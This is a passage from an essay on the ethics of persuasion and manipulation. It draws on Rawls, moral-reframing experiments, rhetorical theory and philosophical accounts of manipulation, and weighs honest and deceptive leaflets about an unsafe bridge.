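Rawls's requirement of openness deals with much of the worry about insincerity. The secular citizen asserts only that a certain conclusion follows from the Prophet's teachings, and she must sincerely believe that it does. She doesn't pretend that the teachings guide her, but she could still conceal why she wants the conclusion. Neblo describes someone who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people, but defends his position with respectable public reasons. He could satisfy a weak requirement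 of sincerity by believing that those reasons are reasonable and that others could give them weight. Neblo therefore argues that Rawls needs a stronger requirement, under which citizens must support whatever they would judge best if they set their private doctrines aside.

Outsiders who argue from believers' own religion can be accused of cultural imperialism, because they reshape that religion to suit liberal institutions. But an argument leaves believers free to reject the outsider's reading of their religion, and the outsider may learn that she was the one who misunderstood it. The state would show believers less respect if it imposed the law without trying to address their convictions. This defence works better for a neighbour than for a government department, because believers may hear a department's suggestions about scripture as instructions.

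An outsider doesn't have the authority to settle what a religion teaches, but she can offer a reading of it if she is competent. Unbelievers can gain that competence through study or rely on scholars within the tradition, as the secular citizen does. A campaigner who has only searched a holy book for a convenient verse lacks it. The objection is a good reason for outsiders to be careful and modest, but not a reason to avoid offering a reading.

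### An atheist quotes scripture

Suppose an atheist wants a Christian farmer, who believes the Bible is the word of God, to support housing refugees in their village. She reminds him that Leviticus 19:34 commands the Israelites to treat the foreigner living among them as one of their own and to love him as themselves. She herself regards the verse as an ancient law with no divine authority. Writers can choose among at least three rules for deciding whether she may use it.

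One rule is to use only premises you accept. In *Power and Persuasion* (2016), Keith Dowding proposes a demanding version of this rule, with two conditions for persuasion that is neither coercive nor manipulative. Persuaders must offer their own reasons for the belief, and they must intend to reach the truth together with the listener. An atheist who supports refugees for other reasons therefore couldn't cite Leviticus to persuade a believer. Dowding admits that perhaps no actual persuasion fully meets these conditions.

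Dowding and Oprea later relaxed the conditions in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, partly because Gregory Whitfield had objected that the originals condemned innocent cases of conjecture. Under the new version, persuaders must think the reason they offer supports the conclusion, though it need not be decisive for them. They must also intend to give relevant and truthful information and not hide anything pertinent about their intentions. A teetotaller may therefore recommend a small brewery's beer as morally preferable to a large manufacturer's, provided she thinks her reasons are good for people who drink.

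The relaxed version also covers the step from premise to conclusion. Dowding and Oprea discuss Moti Gorin's imaginary case of a man who tries to drive someone to suicide with arguments against the existence of God. The man believes these arguments, so he accepts his premises. But he doesn't think God's nonexistence is a reason for suicide, and this makes his influence manipulative.

Rawls's openness suggests a second rule, that a writer may use any premise as long as she says so when she doesn't share it. A third rule would let her use any premise the reader holds without saying whether she shares it. The rules lead to different conclusions in the following cases.

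| Case | Only premises you accept | Any premise, if you disclose that you do not share it | Any premise the reader holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investigator argues from the danger of rusted iron, which everyone accepts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The atheist quotes Leviticus and says she is an atheist | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| The atheist quotes Leviticus as if she were a believer | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
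| The investigator reports a new strength test that residents do not yet believe | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

A rule that writers must accept their own premises would keep them from strengthening beliefs they think are false, but it would also forbid much honest criticism, including the investigator's point about the council's certificates. The rule still allows conditional arguments, though. The atheist does not believe that God commands hospitality to foreigners, but she does believe that anyone who accepts Leviticus as God's word has a reason to house the refugees. If she discloses her disbelief, she is claiming only this, which she accepts, and the farmer can supply the premise that Leviticus is God's word.

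Her disclosure that she is an atheist is also useful to him, because it leads him to check her reading more carefully. If he took her for a fellow believer, he might assume that she had weighed the verse against the rest of scripture and prayed about it.

Even with disclosure, she still has to be honest about the doctrine. Deuteronomy 23:3 bars Ammonites and Moabites from the assembly of the Lord, and if she thinks a fair reading of the whole Bible would go against the refugees, she misleads him by quoting Leviticus alone. Disclosure also doesn't prevent every bad effect. A leaflet that begins "If the council really does lie about everything" may leave some readers more convinced that it does, even if the investigator adds that it doesn't.

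A rule that lets writers use any premise the reader holds, without comment, places almost no limits on the tester. Neblo cites research suggesting that politicians often decide on a policy first and then use polls to pick the most effective justification. The rule forbids only premises that readers reject, so it would also stop the investigator from telling residents anything they are not yet ready to believe.

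The disclosure rule is the best of the three if it also requires writers to believe that their conclusion follows and that they have interpreted the other person's doctrine fairly. The atheist may then write to the farmer, but she has to tell him that she is an atheist.

### Recasting arguments in the audience's moral terms

Political campaigners often appeal to an audience's values rather than its doctrines. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer studied this technique, called moral reframing, in six experiments (Stanford News, 2015). They drew on research suggesting that American liberals care more than conservatives about harm and fairness, and less about loyalty, authority and purity.

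Feinberg and Willer first asked 93 liberals who favoured same-sex marriage to write an argument that would convince conservatives, offering writers who succeeded a chance of a $50 bonus. Only 9% appealed to distinctively conservative values, while 74% appealed to liberal ones and 34% contradicted conservative values outright. When 84 conservatives wrote to liberals in favour of making English the official language, only 8% appealed to liberal values.

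In the other four experiments, participants read short opinion articles, most of them about 250 to 350 words long, and then rated their support for a policy on a five-point scale. For instance, the military article appealing to fairness said service lets disadvantaged people overcome poverty and gain equal standing, while the more usual version said the military unifies the nation and keeps it great. The table gives the main differences among the readers the recast article was meant to reach.

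| Policy | Recast in terms of | Compared with | Readers | Difference in support (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Purity | Fairness article | Conservatives | 0.38 |
| High military spending | Fairness | Loyalty and authority article | Liberals | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty | Fairness article | Conservatives | 0.58 |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty | Article on the history of skiing | Conservatives | 0.52 |
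| English as official language | Fairness | Article on the history of neckties | Liberals | 0.42 |

The comparison with skiing shows that the loyalty article raised support. Without it, the loyalty article might have seemed more persuasive only because the usual fairness article annoyed conservatives. The "conservatives" were fairly moderate, however. Feinberg and Willer estimated the effects for someone one standard deviation to the right of their average participant. In the health care experiment, that person would score about 4.7 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative.

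Later results are mixed. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) lists many successes and several failures. One of the successes was a field experiment on abortion that matched each conversation to the values the person had expressed. In *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated an experiment from *Red, White, and Blue Enough to Be Green* (2016). In two studies, environmental appeals to conservative values did not close the gap between conservatives and liberals.

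Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Feinberg, tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six of the strategies changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. The effects varied little between parties, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that a message works best on the group whose values it targets. On climate change, at least, this study is stronger evidence than the small early experiments.

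Campaigners may also be wrong about what their audience values. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reframing on climate change works when communicators don't make incorrect assumptions. If so, campaigners should ask people what they value instead of inferring it from their party, just as the investigator asked residents why they doubted the report.

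Many people feel uneasy about the technique even when they expect it to work. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to choose between two environmental messages for a conservative audience, and 73% chose the one written in conservative terms, mainly because they thought it would be more effective. Both groups generally felt that the liberal message had more integrity. Those who chose it wanted to stay true to their own values, in effect following the rule that writers should use only premises they accept. But a liberal who thinks loyalty matters somewhat, though less than fairness, can appeal to loyalty without pretending.

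A recast message can match readers' values and still mislead them if its claims are false. The fairness article on the military told liberals that service helps disadvantaged people escape poverty, a claim they could investigate. Liberals who read it became more likely to see the military as a force for fairness, and Feinberg and Willer's analysis suggests that this explains their greater support for military spending. If the claim is true, these readers learned that a policy they opposed serves something they care about.

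The purity article mixed information with disgust by arguing that a lack of insurance means more unclean, infected and diseased Americans. Without the disgust, it still makes the relevant claim that people who can't afford treatment may infect others. The loyalty article described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans. This could correct a prejudice, but it supports same-sex marriage only if readers also think that a country owes its loyal citizens the right to marry. Unless the writer makes that connection, the article merely associates the policy with something readers already admire.

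Flattery can usually be used to argue for either side. Suppose the residents revere the Victorian engineers who built their bridge. A writer could put "Honour the men who built our bridge" on a leaflet for replacing it or on one for keeping it. But if the investigator finds that the builders specified in their drawings that the bridge would need new girders after eighty years, residents who respect the builders have a reason to act, and anyone who doubts the finding can ask to see the drawings.

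## Argument as a two-way exchange

When the atheist tells the farmer that she doesn't believe in Leviticus, she lets him examine her argument as closely as she examined his beliefs. Several modern theorists of rhetoric and argument built their accounts on this kind of symmetry. They judge persuasion by the relationship between the two parties, especially whether the person addressed can respond in kind.

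### The same moves for both sides

Henry Johnstone described argument as bilateral and held that philosophers can argue only from their opponents' own commitments. Goodwin (2001), in *Henry Johnstone, Jr.'s Still-Unacknowledged Contributions to Contemporary Argumentation Theory*, compares his idea of bilateral argument to a game in which each side must allow the other the winning moves it claims for itself. For a writer, this means using only devices that the writer could allow the other side to use.

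Johnstone thought that arguers have a power they can possess only by granting it to others. Force, rewards, punishments and propaganda work in one direction only. A good example of a two-way exchange is Aristotle's reply to Eudoxus, which Sułkowska (2003) takes from Johnstone in *Henry Johnstone's Theory of Philosophical Argumentation*. Eudoxus argued that pleasure is the chief good because adding it to any good thing makes that thing more desirable. Aristotle replied that adding wisdom does the same, so by Eudoxus's reasoning wisdom would be the chief good. Eudoxus can't object to this kind of argument, since he used it first.

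When Johnstone arrived to teach at Williams College in 1948, he was convinced that all knowledge comes down to sense impressions. His new colleagues followed Hegel, whom he thought philosophers had refuted long ago. Angell recounts in *Reflections on Henry Webb Johnstone, Jr* that when Johnstone asked which sense impressions supported their ideas, they asked him about sense impressions. When he explained sense qualities as whatever he was experiencing here and now, they objected that "here" and "now" were themselves abstractions. In the end they argued him into their own position. He later wrote that "to argue is inherently to risk failure". A procedure that guarantees agreement isn't argument, because arguing with people leaves them free to resist.

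The rule seems to condemn leaflet D, which invents a collapse in the next valley, because the tester would hardly want the café owners to print an invented story about engineers taking bribes. But a cynical tester might accept that, and then both sides could give the residents false leaflets while following the rule as worded.

To close this gap, the "other side" has to include the reader, and the reader has to know what the devices are. Johnstone added a condition of this kind. In a 1965 essay very hostile to rhetoric, he wrote that rhetoric is perfect only when it perfectly conceals its own use, whereas philosophers must make their techniques fully known so that the audience can evaluate them as reasons. He later abandoned the hostility but still thought that the most responsible persuasion hides no device.

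In 1981 Johnstone tried to put all this into one formula: we should always act to encourage the capacity to persuade and be persuaded, in ourselves and in others. Walton, in *Johnstone's View of Rhetorical and Dialectical Argument*, explains that arguers must therefore stay open to persuasion and never answer it with violence, but must also take a stand and not simply give in. Crosswhite objects that the formula is circular. Residents who believe leaflet D also show a capacity to be persuaded, so presumably we should encourage only the capacity to be rightly persuaded, but the formula was supposed to tell us what right persuasion is.

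Wayne Brockriede, in *Arguers As Lovers* (1972), looked at the arguer's attitude instead. He used a sexual metaphor to distinguish three kinds of arguer: the rapist, the seducer and the lover. The rapist forces assent through commands, threats and punishments. The seducer gets it by charm or deceit, and doesn't care who the other person is. Both see the relationship as one-sided, while the lover sees it as mutual and sees the other as a person. In Brockriede's terms, a council officer who threatened to fine anyone who defended the bridge would be a rapist, and someone who knowingly printed D would be a seducer.

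Feminist critics objected that Brockriede considers what the arguer intends but neglects how the other person experiences the exchange. An arguer who sincerely regards the residents as equals may still bully them. Brockriede's scheme is also hard to apply to leaflets, because residents cannot see the writer's attitude, just as they could not check whether Quintilian's orator was a good man.

### Writing for every reasonable reader

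In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), the Belgian scholars Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca call an argument persuasive if the speaker claims only that it holds for a particular audience, and convincing if the speaker claims that every reasonable person would agree. They call this second group the universal audience, which the speaker has to imagine because it can't be gathered in one place. Writers can check their text to see which claim they are making.

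"Honour the men who built our bridge" is at most persuasive in this sense, since it means nothing to someone who has no feelings about Victorian engineers. The explanation of corrosion is meant to convince, and so is the reminder about the chapel gallery. Only these residents closed the gallery, but anyone can see why rust in one old structure is relevant to another. An investigator could apply the distinction by asking whether the writer would be embarrassed to show the leaflet to a bridge engineer from another county.

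The writer has to imagine readers who know everything the writer knows, because reasonable people would accept D if they had no way of learning that the collapse never happened. Someone who applies the test carelessly and misses the errors in D could still think it passes.

Johnstone's main objection was that speakers create the universal audience themselves. Once they have imagined what every reasonable person would accept, they can dismiss anyone who disagrees as stubborn, and so convince only an audience they made up. An investigator who had stayed at a desk might have decided that no reasonable person would weigh ninety years of lorries against an engineers' report, and so never have answered that argument. Crosswhite thinks that a revised version of the idea escapes most of Johnstone's objections, but he admits that this one still has some force, because our models of people never capture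 them fully. The practical answer is to show the draft to some people who actually doubt its conclusion.

### Seeking agreement or seeking an effect

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a related distinction in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In communicative action, people try to reach an agreement that each can accept or refuse. Someone who makes a statement claims that it is true, that it is appropriate to make, and that she means it, and the hearer may challenge any of these claims. In strategic action, the speaker treats the hearer's response as an effect to bring about. A robber with a gun does this openly, while a confidence trickster does it covertly by appearing to seek agreement. The trick works only as long as the victim doesn't know the trickster's aim.

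This suggests a test: imagine the writer's aim and method printed at the top of the leaflet. The investigator's leaflet would be just as persuasive if it began, "We want you to stop using the bridge because its girders are corroded." Leaflet D would no longer persuade if it began, "We made up the collapse because it frightened people most." Leaflet B could probably still persuade readers after admitting that it beat dozens of other drafts, at least if the explanation of corrosion is what convinces them. The test separates B from D even though the same contest produced both. The hired writer falls in between. If he admitted that he would have defended the bridge for a higher fee, many readers would trust him less, but they could still check the signs he cites.

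Openness isn't enough, as the robber shows. Habermas also requires that people be free to refuse, and he describes an ideal speech situation in which they speak truly and sincerely, and yield to better reasons. Goodwin thinks that theorists who start from such ideals build the result they want into the model. She compares them to political philosophers who imagine an original state in which people already live together justly. She prefers Johnstone because he starts from conflict between people who may share neither a goal nor a method for settling their differences.

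Her criticism matters in the bridge dispute because many residents think the council wants an excuse to build a new bridge, so they don't regard it as a partner in a search for truth. Habermas's ideal would require them to trust the council, whereas bilaterality requires only that each side accept the standards it applies to the other. If the council demands evidence from residents who think the bridge is sound, those residents can demand the council's inspection records.

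### Trying to win within the rules

A group of Dutch scholars set out such standards as ten explicit rules in a theory called pragma-dialectics. *Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments*, by Jones, Delf and colleagues, adapts them for students. Among other things, nobody may prevent others from stating or doubting a view, and anyone who puts forward a view must defend it if asked. Critics must attack the view their opponent holds. Nobody may falsely present a premise as something everyone accepts, and people whose defence fails must withdraw their claim. Jones and colleagues describe a world that follows these rules as utopian, one in which everyone cares about resolving the argument rather than winning it.

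Because most writers also want to win, Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser added the idea of strategic manoeuvring, the attempt to be effective and reasonable at once. A writer manoeuvres by making three choices, usually together.

The first choice is the topic. The investigator could write about the girders, the cost of repairs, the traffic or the history of the bridge, but picks corrosion because that is what residents doubt. Second, the investigator adapts to the residents by starting from the gallery they closed. The third choice is presentation, such as a photograph of a cracked girder under the headline "Would you have kept the gallery open?" The investigator makes all three choices partly because they will work, which is acceptable under the theory.

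Manoeuvring "derails" when a writer breaks one of the rules in pursuit of effect, and the result is a fallacy. The table compares the investigator's choices with those in a leaflet where the manoeuvring derails each time.

| Choice | Leaflet that stays within the rules | Leaflet that derails | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Explains corrosion, which residents doubt | Reveals that the bridge's chief defender once went bankrupt | Use only arguments that relate to your claim |
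| Audience | Starts from the gallery residents closed because of rust | Says "we all know" the council's certificates are worthless, though many residents trust them | Do not falsely present a premise as accepted |
| Presentation | Asks "Would you have kept the gallery open?" | Says "Only a fool would drive across" | Do not prevent others from expressing doubt |

The second leaflet might contain no false statement about the bridge, and the bankruptcy may be on public record, but the leaflet makes disagreement embarrassing. Whether a move derails the discussion also depends on the context. The bankruptcy would be relevant if the man were asking residents to trust his estimate of the repair costs.

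The rules deal less directly with D. They mostly govern how people treat each other's claims, so the invented collapse breaks one most clearly when a resident asks for evidence and the writer can't supply any. The rules also work only if people are willing to follow them. In *Kinship*, van Eemeren and Houtlosser discuss Johnstone's suggestion that responsible persuasion is the kind that keeps a discussion from degenerating. They observe that logic can help with that only if both parties have committed to the same logical principles.

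### Giving up the intent to persuade

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that there is nothing wrong with wanting to change someone's mind. In 1979 Sally Miller Gearhart, an American feminist and scholar of rhetoric, challenged this by asking whether trying to change another person can ever be an act of integrity. She regarded persuasion as a form of violence. Sonja Foss and Cindy Griffin took up her question in the 1990s and proposed an alternative, invitational rhetoric, in which the speaker gives up the intent to change others. An early statement of it, quoted in The New Work of Composing's *Invitational Rhetoric*, groups conquest, conversion and even advice together because all three involve that intent.

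Such a speaker explains her view fully, and perhaps passionately, but only so that others will understand it, and she tries to understand theirs. They are free to decline the conversation or to disagree, and she will value them just as much if they do. An invitational leaflet about the bridge might describe what the engineers found and how the investigator sees it, then ask residents to come to the chapel on Thursday and say how they see it. The leaflet could succeed without changing anyone's mind.

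Meanwhile, the school bus would still be crossing the bridge. A writer who doesn't mind whether the residents agree respects their freedom but seems to overlook the children's safety.

Critics raised the same problem about injustice. Nina Lozano-Reich and Dana Cloud argued in 2009 that invitational rhetoric assumes oppressors and the oppressed share an interest, and that powerful people often disarm weaker ones by inviting them to share views without criticism. Richard Fulkerson wondered whether Foss and Griffin would really call Martin Luther King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail" an act of patriarchal violence. Gearhart herself used ordinary persuasion to campaign for feminism, gay rights and peace for much of her life, and announced only in 1995 that she would stop.

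*Aggression, Politeness, and Abstract Adversaries* quotes the philosopher Trudy Govier, who denies that persuasion is domineering. She thinks offering people an argument respects them as thinkers who have their own beliefs and can change them for good reasons. Hiding a disagreement would show them less respect. This seems right about the investigator's leaflet, which residents can reject. Govier is talking about persuasion by rational means, so her view doesn't defend D, and she doesn't intend it to.

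Foss and Griffin later moved somewhat closer to their critics' position. In *Integrity in Rhetoric* (2019), they call it partly unfair to condemn speakers for seeking change, because every interaction changes people. In their revised view, someone who makes a full case and lets the audience decide, with no penalty for refusing, can have as much integrity as anyone. They also add a category of benevolent rhetoric for unrequested help offered out of concern, such as campaigns against texting while driving, which would presumably include a warning about a bridge.

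They separate benevolent speakers from those who seek converts partly by motive, which readers again have to guess. Their sharper complaint is that speakers who seek converts listen to an audience mainly to learn how to adapt their arguments to it. That could describe the investigator, who asked residents why they doubted the report and then wrote a leaflet answering them. It depends on whether anything the residents said could have changed the investigator's mind. For example, if a retired steelworker had explained that the engineers measured the wrong girder, an investigator open to correction would not have gone ahead and printed the leaflet.

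### Readers who cannot answer back

All these accounts assume that the other person can speak. Someone reading a leaflet can't put an objection to its writer, a complaint Socrates made about writing in general. Nor can they ask the writer to defend or withdraw a claim. The writer has also had weeks to choose the words, while the reader may have only five minutes to consider them. Even so, some texts are more open than others. Walton suggests that a reader could fault a newspaper editorial for persuading in a way that isn't open, for instance because its writer refuses to consider the opposing arguments fairly.

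A writer can put the reader's objections into the text. Ralph Johnson, in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), treats this as part of what an argument is. He holds that an arguer must anticipate objections and deal with alternative positions as well as offer reasons for a conclusion. *Responding To Objections* (2006) finds a similar intuition in Perelman and Johnstone, that a good argument is one that can withstand serious objections.

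No leaflet can answer every objection, and some don't deserve a reply. It makes sense to include the objections that would most damage the leaflet's case if they were correct, and those that many readers already have in mind. The investigator can find the second kind by asking around. The writer also has to state the objections properly, since it is easy to look fair by refuting a weak version. A resident who believes in the ninety years of lorries should recognise their own view in the leaflet.

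The writer can also show where the claims come from. The leaflet could say who inspected the bridge and when, who paid them, and where residents can read the report. It could also separate what the engineers measured from what the investigator concludes. A telephone number would let residents ask for the evidence and hold the writer to the duty to defend a claim when asked. Few will call, but one who does can tell the others. If D had named the valley and the date of the collapse, a single call could have exposed it.

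Finally, the writer can say what would change their own mind. The investigator could write, "If the second inspection in June finds that the corrosion is only on the surface, we will withdraw this leaflet and say so." The investigator would then be taking the same risk of being wrong that they ask residents to take. The hired writer can't honestly make this promise, because no inspection would change his conclusion while the construction company is paying. Since he could still make it dishonestly, the promise should name an inspection and a date so that residents can hold the writer to it.

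A tester might adopt all three practices if they raised the score. Printing an objection with a decisive reply could easily make a leaflet more convincing, and so could listing sources that nobody reads. The tester and the investigator differ when residents have a good objection that the writer can't answer. Suppose residents point out that closing the bridge will add twenty minutes to every ambulance journey. The tester will cut the sentence about ambulances if it lowers the average belief shift, whereas the investigator should print it and admit that nobody has yet solved the problem.

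## What makes an influence manipulative

A tester who cuts the sentence about ambulances tells residents nothing false, but many people would say the tester manipulates them. Whether they are right depends on what manipulation is. One of the earliest sustained attempts to define it, in 1986, came from medical ethicists who worried about doctors manipulating patients into consenting. Partly for that reason, most definitions concern what people do. Leaflets work by changing what people believe, so some definitions need adapting.

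### Bypassing reason

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, illustrates this with subliminal advertising. If an unnoticed "Drink Coke" message really could make people buy Coke, it would do so without giving them anything to think about. The appearance of a printed text can work similarly. Heavy black lettering made the neighbour uneasy, which made him more confident that the bridge was unsafe, but he never considered the lettering.

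Most of the tactics people call manipulative work through the target's reasoning. In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin imagines a researcher who needs terminally ill patients for a drug trial. He truthfully tells them that the new drug has serious side effects but extends life by twice as much as the standard one. He doesn't mention that this means two months instead of one. His plan works only if the patients weigh the benefit against the side effects, so he relies on their reasoning.

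Manipulation can interfere with reasoning, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a law that increases their own power, but Gorin argues that it doesn't have to. In Gorin's example, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and spends the time until then earning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments. If you later read his diary, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along, even though his arguments improved your beliefs. A newspaper could do the same by printing only accurate stories until the week before an election.

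Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence would include too much. Dressing smartly for an interview would count, because it is meant to impress but is little evidence of what someone is like from day to day. So would showing smokers graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, if the smokers learned nothing new from them.

### Hidden influence and the disclosure test

Other philosophers think manipulation depends on whether people notice the influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They have also defined manipulation in general as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of.

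This definition fits an example of Robert Goodin's well, which Barnhill discusses in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. The American government renamed its War Department the Department of Defense. Defence presupposes a threat, so people who adopted the new name accepted, often without considering it, that someone was threatening the country. If the government had said this outright, they could have asked who the threat was.

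Alan Strudler gives a more precise version. He thinks someone manipulates a person if they change that person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". If a text works only because readers don't know something, it should stop working when they find out. A disclosure test therefore asks whether the text would still work if readers knew how and why the writer wrote it. The imaginary notice at the top of each leaflet, based on Habermas's distinction, was an informal version of this test.

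The test is narrower than the definition it comes from. Leaflet B passes if its explanation of corrosion is what convinces residents, even though the tester's contest is hidden from them. To check whether a text passes, researchers can disclose the writer's purpose to only some readers.

A manipulative text can pass the test of whether it still works when the reader knows what the writer is doing and why. In one of Barnhill's examples, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father, Mike, thinks she should save her money. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Suppose he makes the same appeal in a letter instead, and it convinces her that going would be selfish. The letter may work even if she understands exactly what he is doing and why.

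Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, gives similar examples of flattery and of advertisements that people know are advertisements. He grants that someone like Mike would normally spoil the effect by announcing his purpose, but thinks it is enough for his argument that the target already sees through it. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that influence people see but can't resist is coercion rather than manipulation. Cohen answers with the example of the attractive sales representatives whom drug companies send to doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are so pleasant, and the visits still affect what they prescribe, but it would be absurd to call that coercion.

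A text that manipulates no one can also fail the test. Suppose an engineer writes an accurate leaflet about the bridge and signs it with her initials, because some residents don't trust women on engineering. Those residents would stop believing the leaflet if they knew why she had used initials. She hasn't manipulated them, since her being a woman is no reason to doubt what she wrote. The hired writer's fee, however, does give readers a reason to look for evidence he omitted.

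The test therefore works better if disclosure should count against a text only when it would give readers a good reason to change their minds. But anyone who applies this version needs to know what a good reason is, so secrecy can't be all that makes an influence manipulative.

### Trickery

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that to act manipulatively is to try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that the manipulator thinks apply to that person. Under these ideals, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and people should pay most attention to what matters most. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and a jealousy that Iago knows is baseless.

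Barnhill accepts most of this but excludes lying and intimidation, which she considers separate kinds of influence with their own names. She admits she has no clever way to derive this exclusion. She adds that the lapse must be of a kind that typically goes against the person's interests, or is likely to in the circumstances. This condition is meant to exclude cases like that of an imaginary adviser who tells a president that approving an invasion will help him get re-elected. The president becomes more selfish than he should be, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only informed him.

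Claudia Mills describes trickery more narrowly, as knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. This fits someone who prints leaflet D knowing that no bridge collapsed in the next valley. Mills also says that manipulators judge reasons by how well they work instead of by their quality. Gorin points out that these claims differ. Someone who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works better than a bad one, as the newspaper does until the week before the election.

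### Fear, guilt and graphic warnings

The idea of trickery explains why appealing to emotion can be manipulative in one case and not in another. Barnhill follows the story of Janice's holiday with one in which Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike spends a weekend telling her that this was wrong and that she should return the money. She again feels very guilty and returns it. This time Mike hasn't manipulated her, because her guilt fits what she did, unlike her guilt about the holiday.

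Graphic warnings can be judged in the same way. A smoker may know that cigarettes cause cancer but seldom think about it. If a photograph of diseased lungs makes her as afraid as the danger warrants, it brings her feelings into line with what she already knows. Noggle calls this kind of influence "non-rational counselling". His example is someone who describes starving children vividly so that the listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves.

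An influence can be manipulative even when what it shows is accurate. Suppose a food harms one person in ten million, and a campaigner who knows this puts a real photograph of a victim on every packet. The photograph would make shoppers far more frightened than they should be.

People can disagree about whether an appeal to fear is manipulative because they disagree about the danger. In the 1964 American presidential election, Lyndon Johnson's campaign broadcast the "Daisy" advertisement, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. A voiceover hinted that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, observes that people often treat the advertisement as a paradigm of manipulation, though it is hard to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear.

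On his 1996 definition, the answer depends on whether the campaign was trying to make viewers more afraid of Goldwater than it thought they should be. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, under which the answer depends on how dangerous Goldwater really was.

### The feeling of clarity

A writer can also mislead readers by making a subject feel simpler than it is. Barnhill describes a member of Congress who gives a speech full of acronyms and obscure programmes, then holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down and says the economy will tank if the bill passes. By then the listeners are so confused that they welcome anything they can follow.

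In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that people need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough, because nobody can investigate everything. Nguyen suggests that they often rely on a feeling of clarity, which usually comes with understanding. They keep thinking while they are confused and stop once things feel clear. A writer who can produce this feeling without the understanding can therefore get readers to stop thinking before they notice what is wrong.

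A manipulative writer can give readers an imitation of the abilities that come with understanding a subject, such as classifying new cases, seeing connections, producing explanations and passing them on to others. A conspiracy theory makes all of this feel easy, and its inventor has an advantage over honest writers because the theory doesn't have to be accurate.

Suppose a leaflet defending the bridge says, "The council wants a new bridge, and that explains everything." A resident who accepts this can immediately explain why the report appeared this year and why the council chose those engineers. If a second inspection finds corrosion, she can say the council bought the inspectors. If it finds none, she can say the council was caught lying. She feels she understands the dispute, but her theory fits either result, so it can't help her find out whether the bridge is safe.

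The investigator's comparison between a rusting girder and a decaying tooth also makes things feel clear, but a reader who understands it can make a new prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as that a fresh coat of paint won't make the girder strong again.

Numbers can also create false clarity. One of Nguyen's examples is the Human Development Index, which reduces a country's quality of life to a single score. A leaflet that rated the bridge "31 out of 100 for safety" would seem more exact than a paragraph about girders, but residents would learn less from the score.

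Nguyen presents the account as a plausible hypothesis that would explain findings from several fields. If it is right, Locke was too trusting when he asked only for order and clearness in writing meant to inform, since the conspiracy leaflet has both. Clear writing helps the side with better evidence only if readers keep checking after the matter feels settled. The leaflet's readers reason a great deal, so it doesn't bypass their reasoning. But if the writer knows the theory is empty, the leaflet is trickery in Noggle's sense, because it draws readers' attention away from the girders.

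### Failing to track reasons

Gorin thinks deception, harm and bypassed reasoning are all signs of a more general fault. In his view, manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Someone who argues sincerely wants you to be convinced for the right reasons. If he realises halfway through that his argument is unsound, he will normally stop, even if it is convincing you, but a manipulator has no reason to stop as long as the argument is working.

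Well-meaning people can also manipulate others in this sense. Patients are more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. A doctor who believes a patient needs the operation may choose the first wording only for this effect, even though she would stop recommending surgery if she learned it was the wrong treatment. Gorin calls this paternalistic manipulation. A decent investigator who printed D to keep the school bus off the bridge would be doing something similar, but with a lie.

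Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make someone's deliberation worse. By that standard, the newspaper isn't manipulating anyone when it prints accurate stories. In 2025 Massimo Renzo defined manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action. The manipulator wants them either to act against those reasons or to do the right thing for the wrong reason.

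Renzo is writing about action, but his second possibility can be extended to belief. If a red headline has made a resident more confident that the bridge is unsafe, she may be right, but the headline's color is not evidence for her belief.

Gorin's definition seems to include too much. Suppose a bus company prints an accurate comparison of fares and petrol costs only because it sells tickets, and would have printed anything else that sold more. Few people would call the comparison manipulative, because readers expect the company to want their money and can check the figures.

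Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss a harder case from Gorin, in which a politician who doesn't care about the environment wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting it. They think this seems manipulative because she uses the voters purely as instruments. She is insincere, but the voters have still heard good arguments for something true. Klenk's own definition is broader in one respect, since it requires only that the influencer disregard whether a method reveals reasons.

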